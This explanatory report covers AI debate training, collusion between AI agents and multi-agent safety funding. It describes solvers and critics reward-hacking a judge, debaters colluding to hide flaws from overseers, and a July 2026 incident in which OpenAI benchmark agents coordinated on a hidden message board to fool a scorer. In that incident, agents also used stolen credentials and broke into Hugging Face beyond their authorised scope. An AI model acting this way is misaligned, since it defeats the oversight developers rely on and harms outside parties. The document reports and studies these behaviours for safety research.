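Without a critic, the solver soon learned to persuade the judge with wrong solutions, a form of reward hacking, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed close to the truth for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the baseline and 77.3 per cent for a model trained with the true answers. The gain over the baseline is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer who lacks the true answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

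The critic cheated too when it had no word limit. It wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but prevented more detailed explanations. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training. They report that in similar work by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

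All of those judges were machines, but Carro, Mester and colleagues also tested people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They recruited 507 people for five experiments on scientific topics they were unlikely to know, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, with three turns each. The researchers chose the sample so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. They ran similar tests with AI judges.

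| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gain for people was statistically significant, and a single adviser produced no gain, which supports the idea that an opponent helps. But individual judges who had read a debate were still wrong in more than two cases out of five, and guessing at random would be wrong in half. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the rise was not statistically significant, so the claim needs more evidence.

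Debate did not consistently make AI judges more accurate, and developers will probably use AI judges for most training, as Google DeepMind did. The result for Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that debate can lower a judge's accuracy, though it was not statistically significant. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help either. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

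Most of this evidence concerns short exchanges. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals after the first criticism made no measurable difference, so their results mainly support a sequence of answer, criticism and verdict. In the notation above, that sequence is ∃*x* ∀*y*, which is only the second layer; reaching PSPACE takes many turns. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that a rebuttal made up for a weaker judge during training. In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies and funds AI safety, notes that gains beyond two turns have been hard to demonstrate. It lists testing a probabilistic protocol like the prover and estimator as an open task.

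### Why a contest counts as alignment

Debate involves at least two agents, and often a third as judge, but it has only one principal, like an assistant that directs its own subagents. Whoever trains the system sets the question, the rules and the rewards, and no outside party loses anything when a debater loses.

A judge who split the victory between Alice and Bob to be fair would have failed to answer the question, whereas a good solution to Ruth and Omar's conflict over their meeting time had to take both preferences into account.

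Alice and Bob have no cooperation problem in Dafoe and colleagues' sense, because their rewards always add up to the same total and their joint welfare never changes. The accuracy figures above all measure whether a judge evaluated an answer correctly, which matters to the principal. Since the trained system can later answer without an opponent, debate may produce a single, more honest assistant.

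### If the debaters cooperate

Like the buyers in the example with two shops, Ruth benefits when others fail to cooperate. The buyers paid less because the shops competed, and Ruth learns the truth because the debaters expose each other's flaws. Suppose both debaters' answers contain a flaw, and each debater can expose the other's flaw or keep quiet. If only one exposes a flaw, it wins and receives 1. Otherwise the judge tosses a coin, so each receives ½ on average.

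| | Bob exposes | Bob keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Alice exposes | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| Alice keeps quiet | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |

Each debater does better by exposing the flaw, whatever the other does. They also have nothing to gain from a secret agreement, since each scores the same if both stay silent as if both expose the flaw. Two shops could earn more by both keeping prices high day after day, but debate is zero-sum, and Irving and colleagues point out that repeating a zero-sum game does not change the best way to play it.

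This protection lasts only as long as winning is the debaters' only goal. Suppose both also aim to keep the flaws unnoticed, perhaps because the flaws are weaknesses in a program that they could use later. If silence is worth an extra 0.2 to each of them, the payoffs become the following.

| | Bob exposes | Bob keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Alice exposes | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| Alice keeps quiet | 0, 1 | 0.7, 0.7 |

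This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so if the debaters meet often, fear of retaliation can keep them quiet, just as it kept the shops' prices high. If silence is worth more than ½ to each debater, neither gains by objecting, even in a single debate. A judge who hears no objection to an answer will tend to trust it more, so a debate between colluding systems could be worse than no debate.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest. They decided against it because the judge has no independent measure of honesty, so the debaters could agree on consistent lies and both collect the reward. They also recognised that one debater might break into the software that runs the debate and arrange for both to win forever. Hammond and colleagues make the general point in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that safety schemes that set AI systems against each other work only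 if the systems do not collude.

Using two copies of one model, as Kenton and colleagues did, keeps either side from being much stronger than the other, but it may also make collusion easier. If each copy expects the other to reason as it does, it may consider only the outcomes in which both act alike, which are mutual exposure, worth ½, and mutual silence, worth 0.7. Both would then stay silent without exchanging a message. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, UK AISI warns that AI systems may coordinate without communicating, in ways that people would not expect and would find hard to detect. It asks researchers to define exactly what kind of independence between models schemes like debate require.

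More openness between the debaters would not necessarily solve this. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's internal computations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. But UK AISI notes that AI systems that can show each other their code or reasoning can also make more credible commitments. Those commitments could include a promise to keep quiet. UK AISI therefore asks how visible agents should be to one another to discourage collusion.

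Debaters may agree because both have found the right answer. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to stick to opposing positions, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards the same one. But debaters may also agree because they are colluding, and a judge can't easily distinguish this from honest agreement.

A single debater can cause the same failure by not looking for an objection that it could have found. UK AISI suggests testing for this by holding one debater fixed and training the other against it. If the fixed debater's reward drops sharply, the other debater had missed objections in earlier debates, possibly on purpose. The test would also work against some forms of collusion, but only if the new training gets the second debater to stop withholding objections.

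Researchers who work on cooperation study when agents can trust one another's promises, usually so that they can make agents like Ruth's and Omar's assistants keep a bargain. They need the same knowledge to make debate safe, where they use it to remove the conditions that let the two systems trust each other's promises.

### Who pays for it

The Alignment Project, an international fund led by UK AISI, pays for many kinds of alignment research. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million. On 20 February 2026, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the total had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It also announced that the first grants would go to 60 projects in eight countries. More than 800 applicants competed for them, according to UK AISI's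 *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists economics and game theory among the fund's fields, along with cognitive science and cryptography. One funded project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, studies how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and whether designers can influence that behaviour by choosing what the system remembers. Another project, at the non-profit LawZero, includes one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. Both projects use ideas about several interacting parties to make AI systems easier to control.

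UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* names two challenges that projects should address. They are preventing AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if they try, and designing systems that don't try. UK AISI says that many of its alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate because its teams have worked on those topics so far, not because it considers other topics less important. One of its questions is how a debater with its own goals would choose what to reveal, and under what assumptions debate would then fail.

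The agenda gives collusion and commitment their own section, on the grounds that some alignment proposals need independent AI systems to oppose or monitor each other. Neither challenge concerns the joint welfare of people with different interests. A study of how two debaters might reach a secret agreement would fit the agenda easily, but a proposal to help Ruth's and Omar's assistants bargain would have to show how it reduced the risk from misaligned systems. Whether a project counts as alignment research therefore depends on more than its use of game theory.

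The government had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but it did not happen as planned. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, by August applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. There are therefore no second-round awards from which to judge whether the balance of topics has changed.

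Private funding for this kind of work has grown well beyond the fund's size. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant to a new alignment organisation of $108 million, plus a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate paper, is part of the organisation's scientific leadership.

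## Many agents under one developer: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Debate depends on AI systems not teaming up against their developer. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI teamed up, although OpenAI had meant to keep each one isolated. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. All the agents had the same principal, so the trouble did not come from conflicting interests among principals.

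OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken in the required way, so many agents could not complete their tasks honestly. Some found they could leave notes for one another in a shared software service. Between 8 and 13 July, agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, largely about ways to cheat.

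According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task, although Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking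 for answers to the test. The agents believed, however, that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have handed in their flags and passed.

These conclusions about motive are based on what the agents wrote while reasoning. The investigators had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as trying to help other agents. Most gave several reasons, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail.

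### An alignment failure repeated 700 times

The simplest explanation is that every agent should have declined and almost none did. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw, and many agents recognised that the attack was not allowed. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it, so declining was possible. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a human, but none did. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

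Single agents had also behaved like this before they had a group to join. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried and failed to get around the block on its internet access. On 13 May, an agent with internet access searched Hugging Face for a missing file using somebody else's credential. It is less surprising that 700 agents did this, given that one had already done it to finish a routine task.

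In the delegation model's terms, these agents had low alignment with their principal and considerable collective capability. Their skill at cooperating made things worse for OpenAI and Hugging Face, much as sellers who collude leave buyers worse off.

### What the group added

The attack nevertheless combined the work of many agents. One found working credentials and later the first way to extract data, another gained deeper access, and hundreds more reproduced and extended these results. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

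Some of the group's experiments made no sense for a lone agent. An agent could help the others learn about the scorer by finishing its own task, but that was too late for it to use the information itself. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, sometimes under pressure from agents that acted as recruiters. One coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it.

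Sharing discoveries can change the outcome even if each agent's alignment stays the same. Suppose every agent would break into an outside company if it knew how, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way by itself. A developer who tests 100 agents separately has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no break-in. If 1,000 agents then work without contact, one gets in on average. If they share discoveries, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one finds a way in and all 1,000 can use it, so the average number that get in rises from 1 to 632.

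Being in a group may also have made the agents more willing to take part. Of 533 agents that were already active on the message board, over 90 per cent soon joined the attack. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but argued for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few reported their concerns to the message board instead of to people. Agents also occasionally restrained one another. One asked whether it could email a researcher to request access to data. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected had itself found the credentials and the first way to extract data from Hugging Face.

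Tests of isolated agents could have revealed the willingness to attack, but would have missed the sharing, the volunteers and the influence of peers. A tester could give a single agent a working credential and a few messages that seem to come from other agents, then see what it does. To learn whether agents would set up a message board, follow coordinators and recruit volunteers, a developer needs system-level evaluation, which tests how a population of agents behaves.

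### The missing comparison

The best way to separate the two explanations would be to run the same model on the same tasks, with the same access to Hugging Face, once with the message board and once without. Neither report describes such an experiment. Wijk and colleagues could not run one, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model.

They also had no mandate to study how the behaviour arose in training, which may matter most. According to OpenAI's report, the research model's training overlapped with a period when agents were already using an improvised message board, so the model may have learned to look for one. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from each other. If training produced a habit of helping other agents against the developer's wishes, the habit is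 a flaw in each agent, and retraining could address it. But the habit would appear only when other agents were present, so both explanations would be partly right.

The agents on the message board were not a typical sample either. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. We don't know what the others would have done.

Another weakness is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They warn that its summaries may overstate how well the agents coordinated, which would exaggerate the group's contribution. They also warn that the summaries may be too charitable about deception, which would understate each agent's misalignment. OpenAI set the dates and agreed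 the questions in advance, and it could remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators say any removal important to their conclusions was disclosed.

The findings are still bad news for debate between copies of one model. Most of these agents were copies, and many helped one another even though it somewhat hindered their own tasks. Debate training may remove this tendency, but a developer would have to check that it had.

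### Collusion inside a cooperative team

Controlled experiments can supply the comparison that the breach lacks. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, first released in February 2026) studies teams of language-model agents that share one objective. The teams transfer hospital patients, divide up software work or schedule meetings. The agents talk for several rounds, then each one acts. The researchers know how much every combination of actions is worth to the team and how much each agent contributes, so they can measure whether a subgroup gained at the others' expense.

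They do this with regret, which is the extra reward an agent could have earned by changing only its own action. A subgroup's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If two colluding agents could each have earned 1 more and the others could each have earned 3 more, the pair's advantage is 2. Separately, GPT-5.4 read the agents' messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

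In the main experiment, two agents got a private channel. Some pairs got only the channel, while others were also told to maximise their own joint reward. The researchers compared both conditions with teams that had only a public channel, using 19 models.

| | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
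| Models in which the collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues take the 11 models as a sign that most models have some tendency to collude without being told to, but 11 of 19 is weak evidence for that. If the private channel had no effect, and each model were equally likely to show a small rise or a small fall, 11 or more would show a rise about one time in three. The chance of 15 or more is about 1 in 100, so the effect of the instruction is much better supported.

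Even if the advantage is real, it might come from harmless coordination. In one sample message, an agent on a private channel only suggests that the two agents avoid picking the same task. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk. Pairs without the instruction also did less damage to the team's total.

The experiments are more convincing about detection. Agents often planned in their messages to collude and then chose ordinary actions, while other pairs gained an advantage without saying anything the judge found suspicious. Someone who checked only the messages, or only the actions, would misjudge many cases. The team's total can also hide collusion. In the hospital, the researchers told some subgroups to favour themselves without lowering the total. Subgroups that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained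 an advantage, while the team did about as well as one with no colluders.

Two remedies, auditing the private channel and verifying agents' claims instead of trusting them, significantly reduced collusion. But these tasks were short, most teams used a single model throughout, and the researchers knew in advance which agents might collude. At OpenAI, the agents worked for days, and nobody had told the people monitoring them which ones to suspect.

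### What one developer can do about it

Both remedies require someone who can read every agent's messages, which a single developer running all the agents can do. Wijk and colleagues were able to trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that posted them because OpenAI had the records of almost every agent involved, including the agents' private reasoning.

OpenAI could also stop the agents without anyone else's consent. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym and cut the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July it had shut down all work that used the family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped training the model involved and any derived from it. OpenAI's plans include changes to training, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and tighter security. It could also remove the impossible tasks that led agents to cheat. None of this involves bargaining, because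 in this test the agents have no legitimate interests of their own to set against OpenAI's.

These powers help a developer only if it notices the problem. An OpenAI team saw message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff followed up an alert and found agents using an improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed the route the agents had been using and wiped their messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. It accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signs could have prompted a faster response.

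Retraining one model also would not have removed what its agents had already stored for others to find. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems.

If the 700 agents had instead belonged to 700 firms, each firm could have retrained or stopped only its own agent, and withdrawing one would have left 699. No firm would have held enough of the records to reconstruct what the group had done. Some might not have wanted to stop their agents, which were gaining while Hugging Face bore the harm. The firms would have needed a shared rule, a regulator or a platform with authority over all of them. Remedies that rely on one deployer, which a $10 million funding call excluded in 2026, would not have been available.

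## Critch and Krueger's case for funding multi-agent work separately

If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had belonged to hundreds of firms, no firm would have had much reason to pay to prepare a joint response. Critch and Krueger argued in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that research on one person and one machine would not prepare the world for such situations. They focus on existential safety, or preventing AI from causing human extinction, but much of their reasoning also applies to smaller harms.

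### Four kinds of delegation

Critch and Krueger treat the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more AI systems. They name each case by the number of human stakeholders, followed by the number of systems.

| Name | Example |
|---|---|
| Single/single | A chief executive gives a task to one AI assistant |
| Single/multi | A company runs a fleet of AI systems |
| Multi/single | A committee from several institutions oversees one system that distributes electricity |
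| Multi/multi | Competing investors use trading programs, as in the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 |

An institution counts as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Programs count as several systems if each is closely integrated internally but has only limited connections to the others. OpenAI's agents were therefore a case of single/multi delegation, even though most were copies of one model.

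Adding stakeholders or AI systems creates new problems. A shutdown procedure that is safe for one agent may be dangerous when a thousand agents follow it at once, just as a hospital can cope when one doctor stays home ill but not when all of them do. A committee overseeing one system needs to be able to discuss shutting it down without the system finding out and making shutdown harder. With several stakeholders and several systems, "alignment" could mean that each system serves its own stakeholder or that the systems as a group do what the stakeholders want. Critch and Krueger prefer the word "delegation" partly because of this ambiguity.

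### From one system to many

Critch and Krueger expect any success with single/single delegation to soon turn into multi/multi delegation. They call this the multiplicity thesis. Once a powerful system reliably does what one person wants, outsiders will want a share of control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, while rival groups try to build their own.

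Progress on alignment could do harm. Research on single/single delegation helps researchers understand the more complicated cases, but it also lets companies sell systems that each serve a different customer before anyone knows how those systems will affect one another.

Critch and Krueger acknowledge that people might still cope, as governments signed a ban on ozone-damaging chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. As evidence for the opposite view, they cite the flash crash and the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind the machine gun and mustard gas. They don't predict which view is right, but they make the value judgement that it is wise to study multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world urgently needs the answers.

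Critch and Krueger also say that they are not ranking their 29 research directions. They argue for starting the work, but to justify funding it separately they would also have to show that nobody else would pay for it.

### The argument from neglect

Most of that second argument comes from Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), a post that rates ten fields for researchers choosing what to work on. Critch says almost nothing about funding there, except that he hopes "more resources and influence" will go to the areas of computer science most in touch with society-wide values. But grants, like a researcher's time, do the most good where nobody else would have done the work, so the argument applies to funding too.

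Critch expects companies to pay for preference learning and robustness whatever anyone else does, because advertisers have always needed to learn what people want and AI products have to keep working when conditions change. He concludes that extra contributions to these fields, and to alignment generally, mostly help companies release powerful systems sooner. He sees this as a drawback because it leaves less time to negotiate treaties on AI.

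Critch distinguishes accidents, which hurt the people a system serves, from externalities, which hurt others. If an assistant deletes its user's files, the user will complain to the company that made it. If it floods strangers with messages, they can find out whose it is. But if thousands of assistants reserve every table in town, the restaurants lose money and no single assistant is clearly to blame. Critch calls this a multilateral externality. He argues that the law is better at punishing harms that have a responsible party, so companies can release legally acceptable products without solving the harms that don't. In a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he argued that extinction is most likely to come from externalities.

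Suppose a foundation has $1 million to give and two projects each need that amount. One would make assistants follow instructions better and earn their developer an extra $2 million. The other would create a shared protocol that stops different firms' agents from interfering with one another, saving each of 100 firms $50,000. The developer will pay for the first project anyway, so a grant would only replace its money or bring the work forward. No firm will spend $1 million to save $50,000. The firms could split the cost at $10,000 each, but each would rather let the others pay. A grant for the protocol therefore produces $5 million in savings that would not otherwise exist.

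Critch also explains how such research could lead to new rules. Governments are reluctant to demand things that look technically impossible. Companies can more easily claim that a demand cannot be met when the necessary method is ten years away than when it is one year away or already exists. Critch thinks the most useful thing computer scientists can do is anticipate such demands and show that they are feasible. Daniel Filan, commenting on the post, objected that many demands for accountability are unjust or ineffective. For example, established companies sometimes capture their regulator and get rules that are lenient for them and strict for newcomers.

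### Ratings that don't follow the number of agents

Critch scored each field out of 10 on how much it helps existential safety and how neglected it is, and described the scores as entirely subjective. He judged neglect by comparing a field's technical progress with what he thinks the world needs, so a popular field can still be neglected. "Zero" in the second column means that the field's simplest problems involve no human stakeholder.

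| Field | Type | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to new conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of decision-making) | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reducing side effects | Single/single | 4 | 5 | 4 |
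| Human–robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Computational social choice studies how to turn many people's preferences into a group decision. Critch rates it highly because he expects automated systems to act too fast for people to supervise. Other algorithms would then have to hold those systems to account, and they would need principles that society broadly accepts.

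More surprisingly, he gives a low score to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents together by trial and error. He expects companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger people. He thinks the most useful projects get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, which could prevent destructive conflicts. But even those might teach machines to cooperate at the expense of humans. He also forecast that by 2030 nobody could call the field neglected.

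Critch rates interpretability, which makes a system's reasoning understandable to people, an 8 even though it concerns one person and one machine. He thinks its most important use may be to let rival institutions and nations inspect each other's AI closely enough to make agreements. A funder that followed his ratings would support some single-agent work and reject much multi-agent work.

### A web of automated companies

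Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) provides several detailed accounts of how a multi-agent disaster might happen, which the ratings post did not. In these stories humanity dies out because of AI, but no single person or machine is the cause.

In one story, automated companies form a "production web" in which they supply each other until the network can run without input from outside companies, and competition pushes them all to keep producing. Critch and Krueger had described a similar danger in 2020. If automated firms can mine, manufacture and grow without human workers, people lose the bargaining power they have through trade. The firms' resource use and waste could then make the Earth unlivable for humans, with no one in particular responsible.

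Suppose there are 100 such firms, each with different owners. Cleaning up one firm's waste costs that firm 10 and prevents damage of 50, spread evenly over the owners of all 100 firms. Its own owners would pay 10 to spare themselves 0.5, so a firm that serves them faithfully doesn't clean up. The same is true of the other 99, so the result is a 100-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each group of owners suffers damage of 50 that it could have avoided for 10 if every firm had cleaned up.

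Retraining one firm's software wouldn't help, since a competitor would fill its orders instead. The post therefore calls the process "agent-agnostic", meaning it doesn't depend much on which agent does which part. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote as tkgilbert that market roles, such as producer and consumer, explain such outcomes better than the behaviour of particular firms. He would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and where regulation applies.

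### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, who helped devise debate, replied to both posts. He accepted that many important problems would remain even with aligned AI, but disputed nearly every step in the argument from there to Critch's priorities.

He began with the risk that alignment research is meant to reduce, which is that AI systems may try to do things nobody wants. This could be very bad if the systems are much more competent than people. Giving developers better control over what their systems try to do directly reduces that risk. One of Critch's own calculations supports this concern. For a million delegations or AI decisions to have a 55 per cent chance of all turning out safely, each must on average have a 99.99994 per cent chance of being safe. Better alignment is one obvious way to get closer to that figure.

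Christiano and Critch also disagreed about what happens when research makes systems more reliable. Suppose a developer scores its system for reliability and speed. In Christiano's model, it releases the system when the two scores add up to 10. Research that raises reliability from 5 to 7 lets it launch with a speed of 3 instead of 5, so customers get a slower but more reliable system. Critch answered that reliability matters so much that he treats it as the only factor. In his model, the developer launches when reliability reaches, say, 7, so extra research leads to an earlier launch without making the released system more reliable. Neither offered data on how developers decide when to launch. The answer matters because, if Christiano is right, alignment research improves the systems people use, even when companies have their own reasons to pay for it.

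Another objection is that aligned systems could solve the coordination problem. Firms and governments could use them to represent their shareholders and citizens, and systems acting for individuals could take part in markets and elections or help draft agreements. Christiano considers improving existing institutions one of the most important things anyone can do, but he doubts that computer scientists are the best people to do it. Koen Holtman, another commenter on Critch's post, gave the example of companies that make medical equipment, including equipment that contains AI. They must document their development and testing, and a regulator can keep the product off the market. Governments could require the same of other powerful AI without any new technique.

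Christiano also suspects that many multi-agent failures are fundamentally alignment failures. Critch had warned that society would become too complex for people to hold the economy to account. Christiano replied that, if so, people need AI systems that can represent their interests in understanding and changing society, which is a single/single problem. He made a similar point about the production web, arguing that an aligned firm would also be fully automated and produce at close to maximum efficiency, and asking when it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests.

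In the waste example, it never does. Other firms cause 49.5 of the 50 in damage that each group of owners suffers. So the idea of a disaster with 100 aligned firms is at least coherent. Christiano still has a good reply, because all the owners would gain from a binding agreement to clean up, and aligned advisers could warn them early and help negotiate it. Their success would depend on time, trust and enforcement, and even perfectly loyal advisers could each recommend waiting for the others to sign.

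### Critch's answers and the remaining disagreement

Critch replied that giving everyone a loyal and powerful assistant gives each person more power to pursue what they already want, which doesn't necessarily make society healthier. He wants systems designed to fit into society, so that outsiders can see what they do and recognise it as beneficial and fair. Without this, he expects people to fight over the systems and compete to deploy them. He also thinks it unwise to leave questions of social choice to future AI, because people who haven't studied those questions couldn't tell whether the AI's answers were reasonable.

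He attributed the largest share of his estimated extinction risk to causes other than a system being misaligned with its users or creators. He believes that getting the total risk below 3 per cent, or below 1 per cent, requires the kind of design he describes. These are personal judgements, and he gave no calculation for them.

Sammy Martin, another participant, asked why anyone would put all their hopes on alignment when the alternative was relatively neglected. Christiano answered that he wasn't proposing that, and wanted to know why Critch thought the alternative was more important even before accounting for neglect. His question is a fair one for grant-makers too, since a field can be neglected because it has little to offer.

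Vanessa Kosoy was not convinced by Critch's conclusion. She said the choice also depends on how fast each problem would be solved without extra help, how hard each is, whether progress on one has to wait for the other, and how bad the world would be if AI were aligned with only a small group of people. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, estimated a 10 per cent risk of existentially bad alignment failures if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing. He said the figure was that low mainly because of strong existing incentives. He was also much more optimistic than Critch about ordinary governance. People who agree that companies have good reasons to work on alignment can therefore still recommend different research.

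### The premises in 2026

Companies do pay for alignment. Google DeepMind has tested debate training, and OpenAI helped to fund the Alignment Project. But in 2020 a commenter called Nisan doubted that company funding would be enough. Nisan would have accepted Critch's claim if any product that passed internal review and didn't immediately provoke lawsuits could be trusted not to end the world.

Events since then support that doubt. In Microsoft's scheduling test, assistants from leading developers still agreed to meeting times closer to the other side's best time than to their own user's, the kind of fault customers would pay to remove. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, and the victim was another company, so customer pressure could do little to prevent the attack. Commercial incentives have led companies to spend on alignment and build some useful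 assistants, but they have not solved the problem.

The argument from neglect therefore supports funding some alignment work as well as multi-agent work. For example, a safety check might cost $1 million, earn the developer $100,000 in extra sales and spare outsiders $5 million in damage. No developer would pay for it out of self-interest, so a foundation has as much reason to fund it as to fund the shared protocol.

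The premise that no firm profits from fixing harms spread across many firms' systems holds up better, with exceptions. Pricing agents still overcharged in 2026 without exchanging messages, while the newest models in Andon Labs' vending tests no longer formed cartels by email. An emailed agreement can be traced to a model and embarrass its developer, but it is hard to assign fault when two agents keep prices high without communicating. This difference fits Critch's point about responsible parties, although the tests used different models and the vending evidence is thin. A dominant provider may also have a reason to fix shared harms, like the large provider in Shaki and colleagues' model that told its clients to cooperate, so the premise is strongest where many providers compete.

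It is harder to say whether multi-agent safety is still neglected. Governments have noticed it. In August 2026 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Risks and controls for multi agent systems*, which runs to nearly 100 pages before its references and covers failures in agent interaction, their controls and open problems. Researchers also published many experiments on pricing, collusion and shared resources that year. But Critch measured neglect by comparing progress with need, and the need has grown as organisations rapidly deploy agents. The remedies that Nakamura and colleagues tested against collusion, for example, worked on short tasks with suspects known in advance.

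The funding figures suggest that multi-agent work is neglected. Coefficient Giving committed about seven times as much to one new alignment organisation as the foundation that grew out of Dafoe and colleagues' paper had when it began. But these are individual commitments from different years, and they exclude spending by companies and universities. Some alignment funding also pays for multi-agent research, since the Alignment Project's agenda includes collusion and commitment. A proper test would need totals for staff, papers and spending in both fields, and a rule for classifying projects that belong to both.

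The case for funding multi-agent work separately is plausible, but it depends on who else would pay for the work, and the number of agents a project studies is only a rough guide to that. A $10 million funding call in 2026 included "market gap" among its selection criteria, which is closer to Critch's reasoning than a rule based on the number of agents.

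## The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant rules

Critch argued that research does the most good when nobody else would have done it. The Cooperative AI Foundation, the main funder dedicated to cooperative AI, applies a similar test to each proposal. It also has rules about which problems belong to the field, and it usually rejects projects that fall outside them, even on neglected subjects.

### Where the money came from

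In May 2021 the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit, committed $15 million to the new foundation. The Center has since become Macroscopic Ventures, according to the reference page *Cooperative AI Foundation* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism community website.

The funder explained its decision in three sentences on an early version of the Cooperative AI Foundation's website. It said it worked on "how to improve the quality of life of future generations" and supported the foundation's mission of improving the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for all of humanity. It did not mention alignment or explain why it had chosen cooperation over other problems.

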